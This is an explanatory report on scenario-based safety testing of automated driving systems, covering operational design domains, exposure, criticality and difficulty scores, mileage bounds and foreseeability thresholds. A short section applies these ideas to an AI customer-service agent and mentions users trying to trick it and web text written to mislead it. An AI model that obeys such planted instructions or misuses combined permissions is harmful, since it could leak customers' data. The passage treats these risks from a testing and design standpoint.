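# Measuring scenario difficulty to support safety claims in open-ended environments

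## What a safety claim built on scenario tests asserts

Scenario-based testing is a method for judging whether an automated driving system (ADS) is safe. An ADS is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, without a human driver, while it is switched on. Developers cannot test an ADS in every traffic situation, so they pick a set of situations, run the system through them, largely in simulation, and argue from the results that it is safe enough to release. Developers of AI agents, programs that carry out long computer tasks with little supervision, face the same problem when they test agents on sets of tasks.

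Regulators now expect an argument of this kind. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, which take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). The rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The draft set no single performance figure for vehicles (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (session record, GlobalAutoRegs). Manufacturers therefore bear much of the burden of showing that the tests are enough.

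Suppose a manufacturer's case comes down to one sentence: the system passed 98% of our difficulty-weighted scenarios, so it may be released. "Difficulty-weighted" means that hard scenarios count for more in the total than easy ones. For the conclusion to follow, a good deal else has to be true:

- The list contains the situations that the system will meet in service, or at least the missing ones add little risk.
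- The weights bear some known relation to harm. A hard scenario may be so rare that it hardly matters, and an easy one so common that even a small failure rate injures many people.
- The failures in the other 2% are tolerable in kind. Scraped bumpers and dead pedestrians both count as failures.
- There are enough runs behind each result to tell a small failure probability from a very small one.
- A pass in the simulator predicts a pass on the road.
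- The system on sale, and the traffic around it, stay close to what the developer tested.
- Someone has shown that the residual risk, the risk that remains after all safety measures, is acceptable at a score of 98%.

The score by itself establishes none of these.

### The cut-in, and the terms it needs

A scenario describes how a situation unfolds over time. In a cut-in, for example, a car from the next lane moves into the space ahead of a driverless car. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) sorts scenarios into three levels of detail that come from PEGASUS, a German research project. A functional scenario describes the situation in plain words, like the description of the cut-in above. A logical scenario adds ranges, such as a speed of 60 to 120 km/h for the driverless car and a gap of 5 to 60 metres. A concrete scenario fixes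 every value. For example, the driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h, and the gap is 20 metres as the other car crosses the line. If neither changed speed, they would touch after 3.6 seconds. A logical scenario contains an unlimited number of concrete ones, so a tester can run only a sample of them.

Exposure is how often a scenario occurs in real use. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines it as the expected number of encounters with a category of scenario per hour of driving. To estimate it, the method tags recorded driving with activities and states, such as "lane changing" or "driving slower", then searches for the combination of tags that makes up a cut-in and counts the matches.

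A scenario's complexity, criticality and difficulty are easy to confuse. Complexity is how demanding the scenario looks from its contents, such as the number of road users, before anyone runs a system in it. Criticality is how close the scenario comes to harm, usually measured from distances, speeds and the braking needed, so the 3.6 seconds above is a criticality figure. Difficulty is the probability that a given system, or a reference driver, fails in the scenario. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review from the European SUNRISE project, found no accepted definition of complexity and cautions that criticality scores do not by themselves establish the overall safety of a system. A manufacturer that writes "difficulty-weighted" may well have used complexity or criticality in place of difficulty.

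There is some reason to think that difficulty depends partly on the situation, not only on the system. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job. The programs tended to fail on the same inputs, and one explanation was that some inputs are intrinsically harder than others. If so, a cut-in that one ADS fails to handle is more likely than other cut-ins to make another ADS fail.

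Severity is the amount of harm when things go wrong. The car industry's standard for electronic faults, ISO 26262, grades it on four levels, from S0 for cosmetic damage to S3 for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Coverage is the weighted or unweighted share of a defined set of scenarios or conditions that the tests include.

### The risk sum

These quantities fit together in one calculation, with a term for each scenario on the list:

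risk = Σ (exposure × failure probability × severity)

If exposure is measured in encounters per hour, failure probability is the chance of a collision in one encounter, and severity is the average harm in a collision, their product is the expected harm per hour of driving.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) breaks the product into four factors: the rate of the scenario, the probability of a hazardous behaviour in it, the probability that the behaviour leads to a collision, and the probability that the collision injures someone. With invented figures, a car might meet two cut-ins an hour and brake late in one of every 10,000. One late braking in 50 might lead to a collision, and one collision in ten to an injury. That makes 0.0000004 injuries an hour, or one every 2.5 million hours. The split is useful because each factor can come from a different source, such as fleet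 data for the scenario rate and simulation for the collision probability. But if late braking happens mostly in rain, and the engineer worked out the collision probability on dry roads, the product is too low.

The sum also shows that a weighted pass score may reveal little. The following example, again with invented figures, compares two systems on a test of only two scenarios.

| | Test weight | Encounters per hour | System A fails | System B fails |
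|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle cut-in | 1 | 1 | never | 1 time in 10 |
| Hard cut-in | 4 | 0.01 | 1 time in 40 | never |
| Weighted pass score | | | 98% | 98% |
| Failures in service | | | one in 4,000 hours | one in 10 hours |

The two systems have identical scores, but their failure rates differ by a factor of 400. Even if failing a hard cut-in did ten times as much harm as failing a gentle one, system B would still pose forty times the risk of system A.

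Multiplying by severity is awkward because someone has to decide how many scraped bumpers equal a broken leg. Myers and Saigol avoid this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. A regulator sets the highest tolerable rate of fatal outcomes, for example, from any one functional scenario. Dividing that rate by the exposure gives the tolerable failure probability per encounter. If the limit is one death in 10 million hours and the car meets two cut-ins an hour, no more than one cut-in in 20 million may end in a death. Because the limit applies to each scenario separately, a developer who splits one functional scenario into ten gets ten allowances instead of one, unless the regulator lowers the limit to match.

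Exposure is also less reliable than it looks. De Gelder et al. estimated it from recordings of experienced human drivers on a set route. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) argues that exposure cannot be independent of the ADS. For example, more drivers will cut in front of a cautious system that leaves a long gap ahead.

### What makes an environment open-ended

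*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes microscopic risk, the risk a system poses in a single scenario, from macroscopic risk, the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal accidents. Scenario tests measure microscopic risk, but a claim about safety in service also requires macroscopic risk. Adding up the risks from each scenario gives the macroscopic risk only if the list of scenarios is complete.

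An environment is open-ended when nobody can know that the list of scenarios is complete, and when the world it describes keeps changing. Engineers can define the operating conditions of a curtain air bag and recreate them in a laboratory, but road traffic is too diverse and unpredictable for this (Kalra and Paddock, *Driving to Safety*, 2016). Developers narrow the problem by fixing an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and times of day in which the system is designed to work, but unexpected events can still occur on a dry motorway in daylight. The calculated risk leaves out whatever unforeseen scenarios add to the real risk.

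ISO 21448 addresses this under the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise from the limits of a design even though no part has broken. As Betschinske and colleagues summarise it, the manufacturer must show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios also meets the acceptance criterion. The recommended methods are exploration on real roads and long-term fleet testing, because no one can write a test for a situation that no one has imagined. A high coverage figure is not enough to show that the criterion is met. The SUNRISE review describes one measure that divides the ODD into predefined logical scenarios and assumes that these cover all of it, so a full score shows only that the tests covered the predefined scenarios.

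The other difficulty is that the road environment keeps changing. Cities redraw junctions, new kinds of vehicle appear, and drivers who learn that driverless cars always give way may start to cut in more sharply. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a program's reliability is defined only for a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to carry a test result over from one environment to another.

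### Why developers do not simply drive until safety is proved

An alternative that needs no list of scenarios is to drive the cars on the road, with safety drivers if necessary, and count accidents until the rate is clear. The cars would then also meet situations nobody imagined, about as often as they really occur. The obstacle is the distance required, as a short derivation shows.

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

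(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure probability p is the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 cut-in tests without a failure, a tester can claim at this confidence level that the failure probability is below about 1%, but no lower. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

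The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one concrete cut-in 300 times in a simulator that produces the same result each time counts as one trial. "95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have failed at least once in at least 95% of such sets of trials. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the system is this safe.

Simulation makes trials easier to run, but a safety claim can still require tens of millions of them. Myers and Saigol considered a common scenario with a tolerable rate of one fatal outcome in 10 million runs. A system exactly at that limit would complete 10 million runs without a fatal outcome 37% of the time, so such a record is weak evidence that the system is within the limit. By the 3/n rule, the tester needs 30 million runs without a fatal outcome. Two fatal outcomes in 10 million runs would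 not prove the system unsafe either, since a system exactly at the limit produces two or more about a quarter of the time. When the results are inconclusive, the decision goes against whoever bears the burden of proof.

The best-known version of the calculation is Kalra and Paddock's, published by the research organisation RAND. In 2013 Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, which is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015.

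The 275 million miles is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and minor crashes are far more common, so a few million miles with a perfect record would be enough to draw some conclusions about their rates. For deaths, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety". Waymo's fleet has since driven on the order of 275 million miles, but in service, after the decision to release.

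The figure also depends on what counts as comparable driving. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added on a mailing list for safety engineers that test miles count only if they cover the same range of conditions, at the same frequency, as the human miles. Millions of miles on quiet, sunny roads are weak evidence of safety in a wet city at night. Kalra and Paddock noted that excluding motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate per mile, lowers the human death rate and increases the required distance.

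Littlewood and Strigini had made the underlying argument more than twenty years earlier, about software in aircraft, railways and power plants. The requirement most often quoted was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. That was not extravagant, since for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. They asked what an observer should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving a further t hours is

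t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure, which would take a single machine more than 100,000 years. An observer with a prior opinion about the program's reliability can reach a stronger conclusion, but only by relying on that opinion. In one of the paper's examples, someone who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million before testing starts. Repairs add to the problem because a fix may introduce a new fault, and the paper identifies no way to gain confidence in the fix other than another long run without failure. A driverless car that receives regular software updates has the same problem.

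In December 2025 Derek Jones, who works on evidence-based software engineering, objected to this style of reasoning on the same mailing list, complaining that RAND had put simplistic assumptions into basic formulas and seemed to have picked numbers to suit a conclusion. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the assumption of an unchanging car in unchanging traffic is normally wrong but is the most favourable one available, so a claim that fails even under it was too optimistic. His own reservation was that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage, although nobody would develop a vehicle without good grounds for confidence before it drove. How much one can believe after a period of safe driving depends heavily on those grounds. The 275 million miles therefore seems best read as the distance required when mileage is the only evidence.

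Scenario tests are one way to supply such grounds. Myers and Saigol observe that a tester learns almost nothing about a mature system by driving it on an empty road, and that scenario testing can focus on situations where failures are likely. Their method lets the tester run a thousand cut-ins for every empty road, provided that mild and sharp cut-ins occur in the same proportions as in real traffic. However, Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways of reducing test driving and found that all of them had missing links or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could replace it completely.

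## Defining where the system will operate and which scenarios count

The developer first has to write down the operational design domain (ODD), because it determines which scenarios count. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), a standard for automated driving, provides a common vocabulary for this. It sorts operating conditions into scenery (lanes, junctions, road surfaces, temporary structures), environmental conditions (rain, snow, wind, light, wireless connectivity) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). The developer then states which attributes the ODD includes, excludes or allows only under some condition. An invented entry might include motorways with at least two lanes in each direction, exclude snow, and allow driving in rain only below 90 km/h.

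A companion standard, ISO 34504, covers tags, which are labels for sorting scenarios into categories. Tags are mostly qualitative, and users may add their own and set the precise thresholds (ISO, 2024). One company may tag anything under 30 km/h as "low speed" and another anything under 50, so two databases with the same tags may hold different situations. TNO, the Dutch research organisation that led the work, says in *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) that the standard helps manufacturers build a safety argument and authorities check it, though an authority would still need to ask for the thresholds.

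A system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it is designed for, may differ from its target operational domain, which is ISO 34503's term for the conditions where people actually use it. If a robotaxi's ODD excludes snow and the city has snow on five days a year, the target domain includes conditions outside the ODD. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will cover everything that can occur in the target domain. Tests within the ODD therefore don't support a claim that the robotaxi is safe in that city, unless the operator also shows what it does when it snows.

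### From a description of the cut-in to a single run

The PEGASUS project's three levels of scenario exist because different people need different descriptions. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) matches each level to a stage of development. Experts discussing hazards need scenarios described in sentences, engineers writing technical requirements need ranges of values that a computer can read, and testers need exact values to repeat a run.

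Turning the one-sentence description of a cut-in into ranges requires choosing parameters. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) uses the four in this table, plus the speed difference, which can be calculated from the first two. The numbers in the table are invented and extend the earlier example.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
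|---|---|---|
| Speed of the driverless car | 60 to 120 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 40 to 110 km/h, and below that of the driverless car | 80 km/h |
| Gap when the other car starts to move across | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Highest sideways speed of the other car | 0.3 to 2 m/s | 1 m/s |

A logical scenario can include rules like the one in the second row, as well as probability distributions and correlations. The gap in the third row depends on when it is measured. The Japanese framework measures it at the start of the manoeuvre, whereas the earlier example measured it as the other car crossed the line. Two databases can therefore both record "20 metres" for different events. If the gap is 20 metres at the start and the other car needs one second to reach the line, the driverless car closes 5.6 metres in that time, so the time to contact at the line is 2.6 seconds instead of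 3.6.

The number of cut-ins counted also depends on how a cut-in is defined. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) reports 2,992 cut-ins in drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. Its experiment used only the 362 in which the car cutting in was at least 5% slower and less than two seconds ahead. Two analysts with the same recordings could therefore report exposure figures for "cut-ins" that differ by a factor of about eight.

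Menzel and colleagues add that, to turn a concrete scenario into a test, a tester must also specify the expected behaviour, such as braking without a collision, and the test equipment. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. The concrete scenario in the table fixes only attributes, so two simulators could steer the other car along slightly different paths and both run the scenario correctly.

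### How combinations multiply

The cut-in in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) has only two parameters, the gap and the rate at which it changes, and its grid already holds 3,420 concrete scenarios. An ODD has many more attributes than that. Ten attributes with five values each, such as five levels of rain and five road surfaces, give

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations

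for a single manoeuvre. At one minute per run, one simulator working in real time would need more than 18 years. A thousand simulators would need a week, which a large company could afford, but each further attribute multiplies the total by five, and nobody could run even a small part of it on a test track.

Software testers often use pairwise testing, which covers every combination of values for any two attributes rather than for all ten. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one from each pair, and a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough to cover all 1,125. Covering every combination of values for any three attributes takes a few hundred tests.

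Pairwise testing needs fewer tests, but it can miss failures that require three or more conditions at once. Suppose a camera fails to detect a white lorry only when the sun is low and the road is wet. Any three attributes have 125 combinations of values, and 40 tests can include at most 40 of them, so a pairwise set of that size misses at least two thirds. Testing all triples would catch this failure, but could miss one that requires four conditions. Pairwise testing assumes that most failures require only one or two conditions. That may be a reasonable assumption for an ordinary program, but it is less clearly so for a neural network that interprets camera images.

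Choosing five values also leaves the values between them untested. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, point out that dividing a continuous range into bins introduces error into the estimated boundary between passing and failing. If a car passes at a gap of 20 metres and fails at 10, the tests do not show at what gap between the two it starts to fail.

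Another way to reduce the number of scenarios is to argue that one can stand in for others. The Japanese framework considers a large vehicle ahead that hides other vehicles from the sensors. It can hide them in nine positions, depending on the curve of the road. The framework keeps five, partly because a vehicle that emerges from a nearer position leaves less time to react. This argument is easier to explain to a regulator than a combinatorial design. But it assumes that a system that can handle the nearer vehicle can also handle the farther one, which might not be true if the system recognises distant vehicles poorly.

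### Recorded driving, experts and generated scenarios

Unlike the other sources, recordings show how often situations occur. But rare situations may not appear in them, and a recording from a German motorway reveals little about a roundabout in Naples. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) argues that only collaboration can supply enough scenarios to cover a whole ODD. It describes European projects that link separate databases through a common interface.

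Experts can list situations that no one has recorded, but they cannot easily show that the list is long enough. *Safety demonstration for automated road transport* (2024), from the French transport directorate (DGITM), examines this problem. The European regulation on automated vehicles has a minimum set of about ten scenarios, and a list from the American road safety agency has about fifty. When DGITM brought specialists together for a day in September 2024, they came up with scenarios that went beyond the existing lists. The earlier lists were therefore incomplete, and since one day of discussion was enough to extend them, there is little reason to think the new list is complete.

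DGITM also considered generating scenarios by systematically combining road layouts, road users and manoeuvres. This produces far more variety, but DGITM does not think it shows that the designers considered everything foreseeable. It proposes using a regulator's list as a check on the manufacturer. If a listed scenario lies within the ODD and the manufacturer never considered it, the regulator has grounds to suspect that the rest of the analysis is incomplete too. DGITM would not treat passing every listed scenario as a demonstration of safety, because that would shift responsibility for choosing the right scenarios from the manufacturer to the regulator.

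A third source is a statistical model. *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric* (2022) fits one to recorded driving and draws 10,000 new sets of cut-in parameters from it. *Finding Needles in Haystack* (2023) instead uses a model to search for dangerous cases, in which the driverless car travels at 60 km/h and the time to collision falls below one second at some point in the run. The first set of scenarios could help to estimate how a system performs in ordinary traffic, while the second shows where it might fail but not how often. Both models vary only the parameters their designers chose, so a model of cut-ins will never produce a different kind of hazard, such as a mattress falling off a van.

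Weissensteiner and Stettinger combine recorded data with systematic combination. According to an earlier analysis they cite, the two complement each other in revealing hazardous situations. Using both seems a sensible minimum, with expert lists as a check.

According to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, there is no agreed definition of completeness for a set of scenarios. Completeness differs from coverage because it concerns whether the scenario descriptions contain every relevant detail. Which details are relevant depends on the system. If an ADS reacts differently to cars of different colours, a scenario that omits the colour of the car ahead is incomplete. The developers may not know about that reaction until they see it in a test.

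### Turning "reasonably foreseeable" into a number

Under the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The Japanese framework evaluates only events that are both foreseeable and preventable, and leaves the rest to best efforts. Which collisions count against a manufacturer therefore depends on the cutoff for "foreseeable".

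Nakamura and colleagues proposed in 2022 using traffic data to set the cutoff. They fitted a distribution to each parameter of a scenario and took the range that holds, for example, 99% of cases. A cut-in outside that range counts as not reasonably foreseeable. But a fixed percentage doesn't account for how common the scenario is. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, by Erwin de Gelder and Olaf Op den Camp, uses 63 hours of driving that contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. At that rate, the excluded 1% would occur about once every 21 hours. A car ahead slowed down 20.6 times an hour, so 1% of those events would occur about once every five hours.

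De Gelder and Op den Camp therefore set the threshold per hour:

exposure × probability of falling outside the range = threshold

If events outside the range may occur at most once in ten hours, the range for cut-ins must include 97.9% of them. Cut-ins occur 4.71 times per hour, so the remaining 2.12% occur about 0.1 times per hour. The range for braking by the car ahead must include 99.5% of those events.

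They also objected to treating the parameters as independent, an assumption they attribute to Nakamura and colleagues. Suppose one cut-in in 100 has a very short gap and one in 100 has a very large speed difference. If the two were independent, one cut-in in 10,000 would have both. But if a fifth of the drivers who leave a very short gap are also much slower, the true figure is one in 500, and assuming independence would mean dismissing a fairly common scenario. The Japanese framework, which credits the same work by Nakamura and colleagues, treats only the sideways speed as independent. It found that the gap and the speed difference are correlated, and it estimates them together.

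De Gelder and Op den Camp offered two alternatives. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve over each recorded case and adds the curves up, which keeps any correlation between parameters and needs no assumption about the overall shape. The other approach uses extreme value theory, which shows that under mild conditions the cases beyond a high enough threshold follow a known family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. An analyst fits that curve to the most extreme tenth of the data and extends it. The results differ considerably:

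| Limit of what is foreseeable | Method | Threshold: once in 10 hours | Threshold: once in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest speed of a car cutting in, as a share of the other car's speed | Kernel density | 70% | 10% |
| | Extreme value | 81% | 42% |
| Hardest average braking by the car ahead | Kernel density | 3.0 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| | Extreme value | 2.3 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |

If a driverless car is travelling at 100 km/h and another car cuts in at 30 km/h, the cut-in is foreseeable by one method and unforeseeable by the other under the stricter threshold. The methods are not fully comparable, since the kernel method limits several parameters together and allows more than one solution, while the extreme value method limits only one parameter. But a manufacturer could choose either method, and the choice would change its legal duty.

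The data are also thin. The extreme value curve for cut-ins is based on only about 30 events, a tenth of the 297 cut-ins. The recordings came from one route, by day and in good weather. As a rule of thumb, the method needs as many hours of data as there are hours in the threshold, so the 63 hours recorded are too few for a threshold of one in 100 hours. Even that threshold is lax for a large fleet, because a thousand cars each driving ten hours a day would meet about 100 "unforeseeable" cut-ins daily. A threshold of one in a million hours would require roughly a million hours of recordings.

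De Gelder and Op den Camp concede that there is no objective truth for judging which range is better. The Japanese framework bases its threshold on considerations such as social acceptability. Statistics can show what a cutoff leaves out, but someone with public authority has to decide whether the omission is acceptable.

### Narrow domains, and noticing when the car has left one

A developer can make all of this easier by shrinking the ODD. If each of the ten attributes has three values instead of five, the 9.8 million combinations fall to 59,049. The developer then has fewer kinds of scenario to record and list, and can more easily gather data that match the domain.

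A system limited to a defined domain has to detect when it has left that domain. Some limits are easy to check, such as the edge of a mapped area. Others have to be detected by sensors that the condition itself may impair, as fog impairs a camera. ISO 34503 calls for fallback manoeuvres when a car leaves its operational design domain (ODD), but it does not cover the requirements for monitoring the ODD's attributes. It also calls for tests outside the ODD and notes that scenarios may also lie at its boundary.

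The risk total should include the risk from leaving the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose, as an invented example, that the ODD excludes heavy rain, heavy rain starts once in every 50 hours of driving, and the system fails to notice it one time in 100. The car then drives in untested conditions once in every 5,000 hours, or twice a day for a fleet that drives 10,000 hours a day. A more sensitive detector would miss less rain, but it would also stop more cars on the motorway for no reason, which is itself dangerous.

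### What the boundary would be for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of an ODD is a statement of its tools, permissions, users and types of task. Take an agent that answers an online shop's customers. Its tools let it read orders, send emails and issue refunds. Its permissions limit refunds to £50 and to the customer's own orders. Its users are customers, a few of whom will try to trick it, and its tasks concern late, damaged or missing parcels.

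Some of these limits are firmer than any that a car has. Payment software can block every refund above £50, whatever the agent attempts, whereas a car has no control over the weather. Limits on tasks are less firm, because a conversation about a late parcel can drift into a request for legal advice with no clear point at which the agent has left its domain. A single tool can also widen the domain enormously. An agent with a web browser may come across any published text, including instructions written to mislead it, and if it can also run code, its list of tools becomes a poor guide to what it can do.

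Permissions can also create risks in combination. Reading a customer's address and sending an email are both ordinary actions, but emailing the address to a stranger is a serious failure. A developer who checks each permission separately would miss this risk.

The three levels of scenario apply only partly to a customer service agent. "A customer asks for a refund on a late parcel" is a functional scenario. A logical scenario adds ranges for the value of the order and the length of the delay, and a concrete scenario fixes those values, the exact message and the state of the database. But the wording of the message has no scale, so there is no obvious way to define a range that contains 99% of messages. Logs can show how often each type of task occurs, but customers may change what they ask for once they learn what the agent will do.

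Agents can also have trouble leaving the domain safely. The usual fallback would be to stop and pass the case to a person, but if the agent has already issued a refund and not yet cancelled the replacement parcel, stopping leaves the job half done. The tests therefore need to include interruptions at different points in the task.

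## Scoring how hard a driving scenario is

A developer with thousands of concrete scenarios has to decide which to run first and how much weight to give each result. Developers usually do this by scoring every scenario. But a score may measure complexity, criticality or difficulty, and a tester learns these at different times.

| Score | What it would measure in a cut-in | When a tester can know it |
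|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Nearby vehicles, rain, darkness, hidden lanes | Before the test, from the description |
| Criticality | How soon the cars would touch, or how hard the driverless car must brake | Before the test for the starting position, afterwards for the whole run |
| Difficulty | How often a given driver collides | After many runs with that driver, or with a model of it |

A scenario's complexity, criticality and difficulty can differ. A sharp cut-in on an otherwise empty, sunny motorway is simple but critical, while a crowded junction with slow traffic is complex but not very critical. A plastic bag blowing across the road is neither complex nor critical, but it is difficult for a system that mistakes it for an animal and brakes hard. Researchers also use these terms differently. Feng and colleagues, who built the library of cut-ins mentioned earlier, use "criticality" for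 a quantity that includes exposure.

### Measuring how close a scenario comes to harm

Suppose a car cuts in *d* metres ahead of the driverless car, which is closing on it at *v* metres per second. Traffic engineers have several measures for such encounters:

- Time to collision = d / v
- Required deceleration = v² / 2d
- Brake threat number = required deceleration / hardest braking available
- Post-encroachment time = moment the second road user reaches the crossing point − moment the first one leaves it

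The formula for required deceleration follows from how much the gap shrinks during braking. A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* needs v/a seconds to match the speed of the car ahead. It closes at v/2 on average, so the gap shrinks by v²/(2a) metres. Setting this equal to *d* gives a = v²/(2d), the gentlest braking that avoids contact. If the car takes *r* seconds to react, the gap first shrinks by vr metres, and the required deceleration rises to v²/(2(d − vr)).

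Here are two cut-ins with the same time to collision:

| | Fast cut-in | Slow cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 20 m | 10 m |
| Closing speed | 8 m/s | 4 m/s |
| Time to collision | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Gap left after a one-second reaction | 12 m | 6 m |
| Required deceleration after that second | 2.7 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² |
| Brake threat number if the car can brake at 8 m/s² (dry road) | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Brake threat number if it can brake at only 2 m/s² (packed snow) | 1.33 | 0.67 |

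These two scenarios rank equally by time to collision, but the fast cut-in requires twice the braking. On packed snow, its brake threat number is above 1, which means that braking alone cannot prevent a collision. If neither car slows down, the collision in the fast cut-in also happens at twice the closing speed.

Time to collision also assumes that both cars hold their speed, so a car that follows five metres behind a lorry at exactly the lorry's speed has an infinite time to collision. *Fingerprint of a Traffic Scene* (2022) adds that the measure works only when one vehicle follows another and gives unusable results at intersections. Post-encroachment time suits intersections, but a tester can normally calculate it only after the run. It also leaves out how the road users achieved the margin. If one car leaves the crossing point 1.2 seconds before another arrives, the second driver may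 have been coasting or braking as hard as possible.

Some of these measures change during a run depending on how the system responds. In the fast cut-in, the time to collision never falls below 2.5 seconds if the system brakes hard at once, but it may drop below one second if the system hesitates. The lowest value in a run therefore partly reflects the system's performance, and a developer who used it to weight tests would be basing the weights on the test results.

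*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* concludes that no general and objective measure of criticality yet works for all scenarios. Some researchers combine several measures into one, but they have to choose how much each counts.

### When no safe response is left

Another way to rank scenarios is by which responses are safe in them. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) defines one scenario as more critical than another with the same road layout if every response that is safe in the first is also safe in the second.

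The fast cut-in is more critical than the slow one in this sense. Suppose the driverless car starts at the same speed in both and can only hold that speed or brake. It cannot collide with either car in the first 2.5 seconds. After that, the car in the fast cut-in is always farther back than the car in the slow one, so any braking that avoids a collision in the fast cut-in would also avoid one in the slow cut-in.

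Many pairs of scenarios have no such order, though scoring each with a single number would still impose one. One such pair is the fast cut-in and an 8-metre gap closing at 4 m/s. Braking at 1.2 m/s² from the first moment avoids a collision only at the 8-metre gap, while waiting 1.8 seconds and then braking at 6 m/s² avoids one only in the fast cut-in.

As scenarios become more critical, they eventually leave the car with no safe response. Any driver of that car would then crash, so a crash can't be used to judge the quality of the driving. Li and colleagues call it a false rejection when a system fails a test because of such a crash. They also describe the opposite error, false acceptance, in which a system passes without having to do anything.

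A merge shows both limits. A driverless car is about to join a main road on which another car is approaching at 15 m/s, the speed limit. The driverless car would reach the merge point in three seconds at full acceleration, or in four at its present speed. If the other car is less than 45 metres from the merge point, no driver could merge ahead of it, and the only safe choice is to wait. If it is more than 60 metres away, the driverless car would get there first even if it had not detected the other car. Distances from 45 to 60 metres test whether the driverless car speeds up enough to merge, and distances just under 45 metres test whether it waits.

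Programs that search automatically for dangerous scenarios tend to exceed these limits. According to a manual analysis cited by Li and colleagues, other vehicles were at fault in 151 of the 192 crashes produced by the tool AV-Fuzzer. Another method, which placed vehicles at random and kept their speeds constant, produced 1,109 crashes, and the other vehicles were at fault in all of them.

These figures measure blame, but a driver can often avoid a crash that would be someone else's fault, for example by braking in time when another car runs a stop sign. Li and colleagues would exclude such cases from tests of normal operation, in which they assume that other road users obey the rules. That is reasonable for finding faults in an autopilot, but less so for a claim about harm, because other people's mistakes injure passengers too. A tester who includes these cases has to separate the crashes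 that a good driver could have avoided from the unavoidable ones. Unavoidable crashes don't help in comparing two systems with the same brakes, since both fail, but they still belong in the risk sum because people are hurt in them.

### Scoring a scenario from its contents

The most common kind of complexity score adds up features of the scene. In *Complexity Quantification of Driving Scenarios with Dynamic Evolution Characteristics*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) put weather, light and time of day in one group and slipperiness and obstacles in another. They score each group by multiplying each feature's value by a weight and adding the products. A third score covers other road users. Each one contributes according to its type, its distance and how much of it is hidden, and they multiply the sum by the driverless car's speed.

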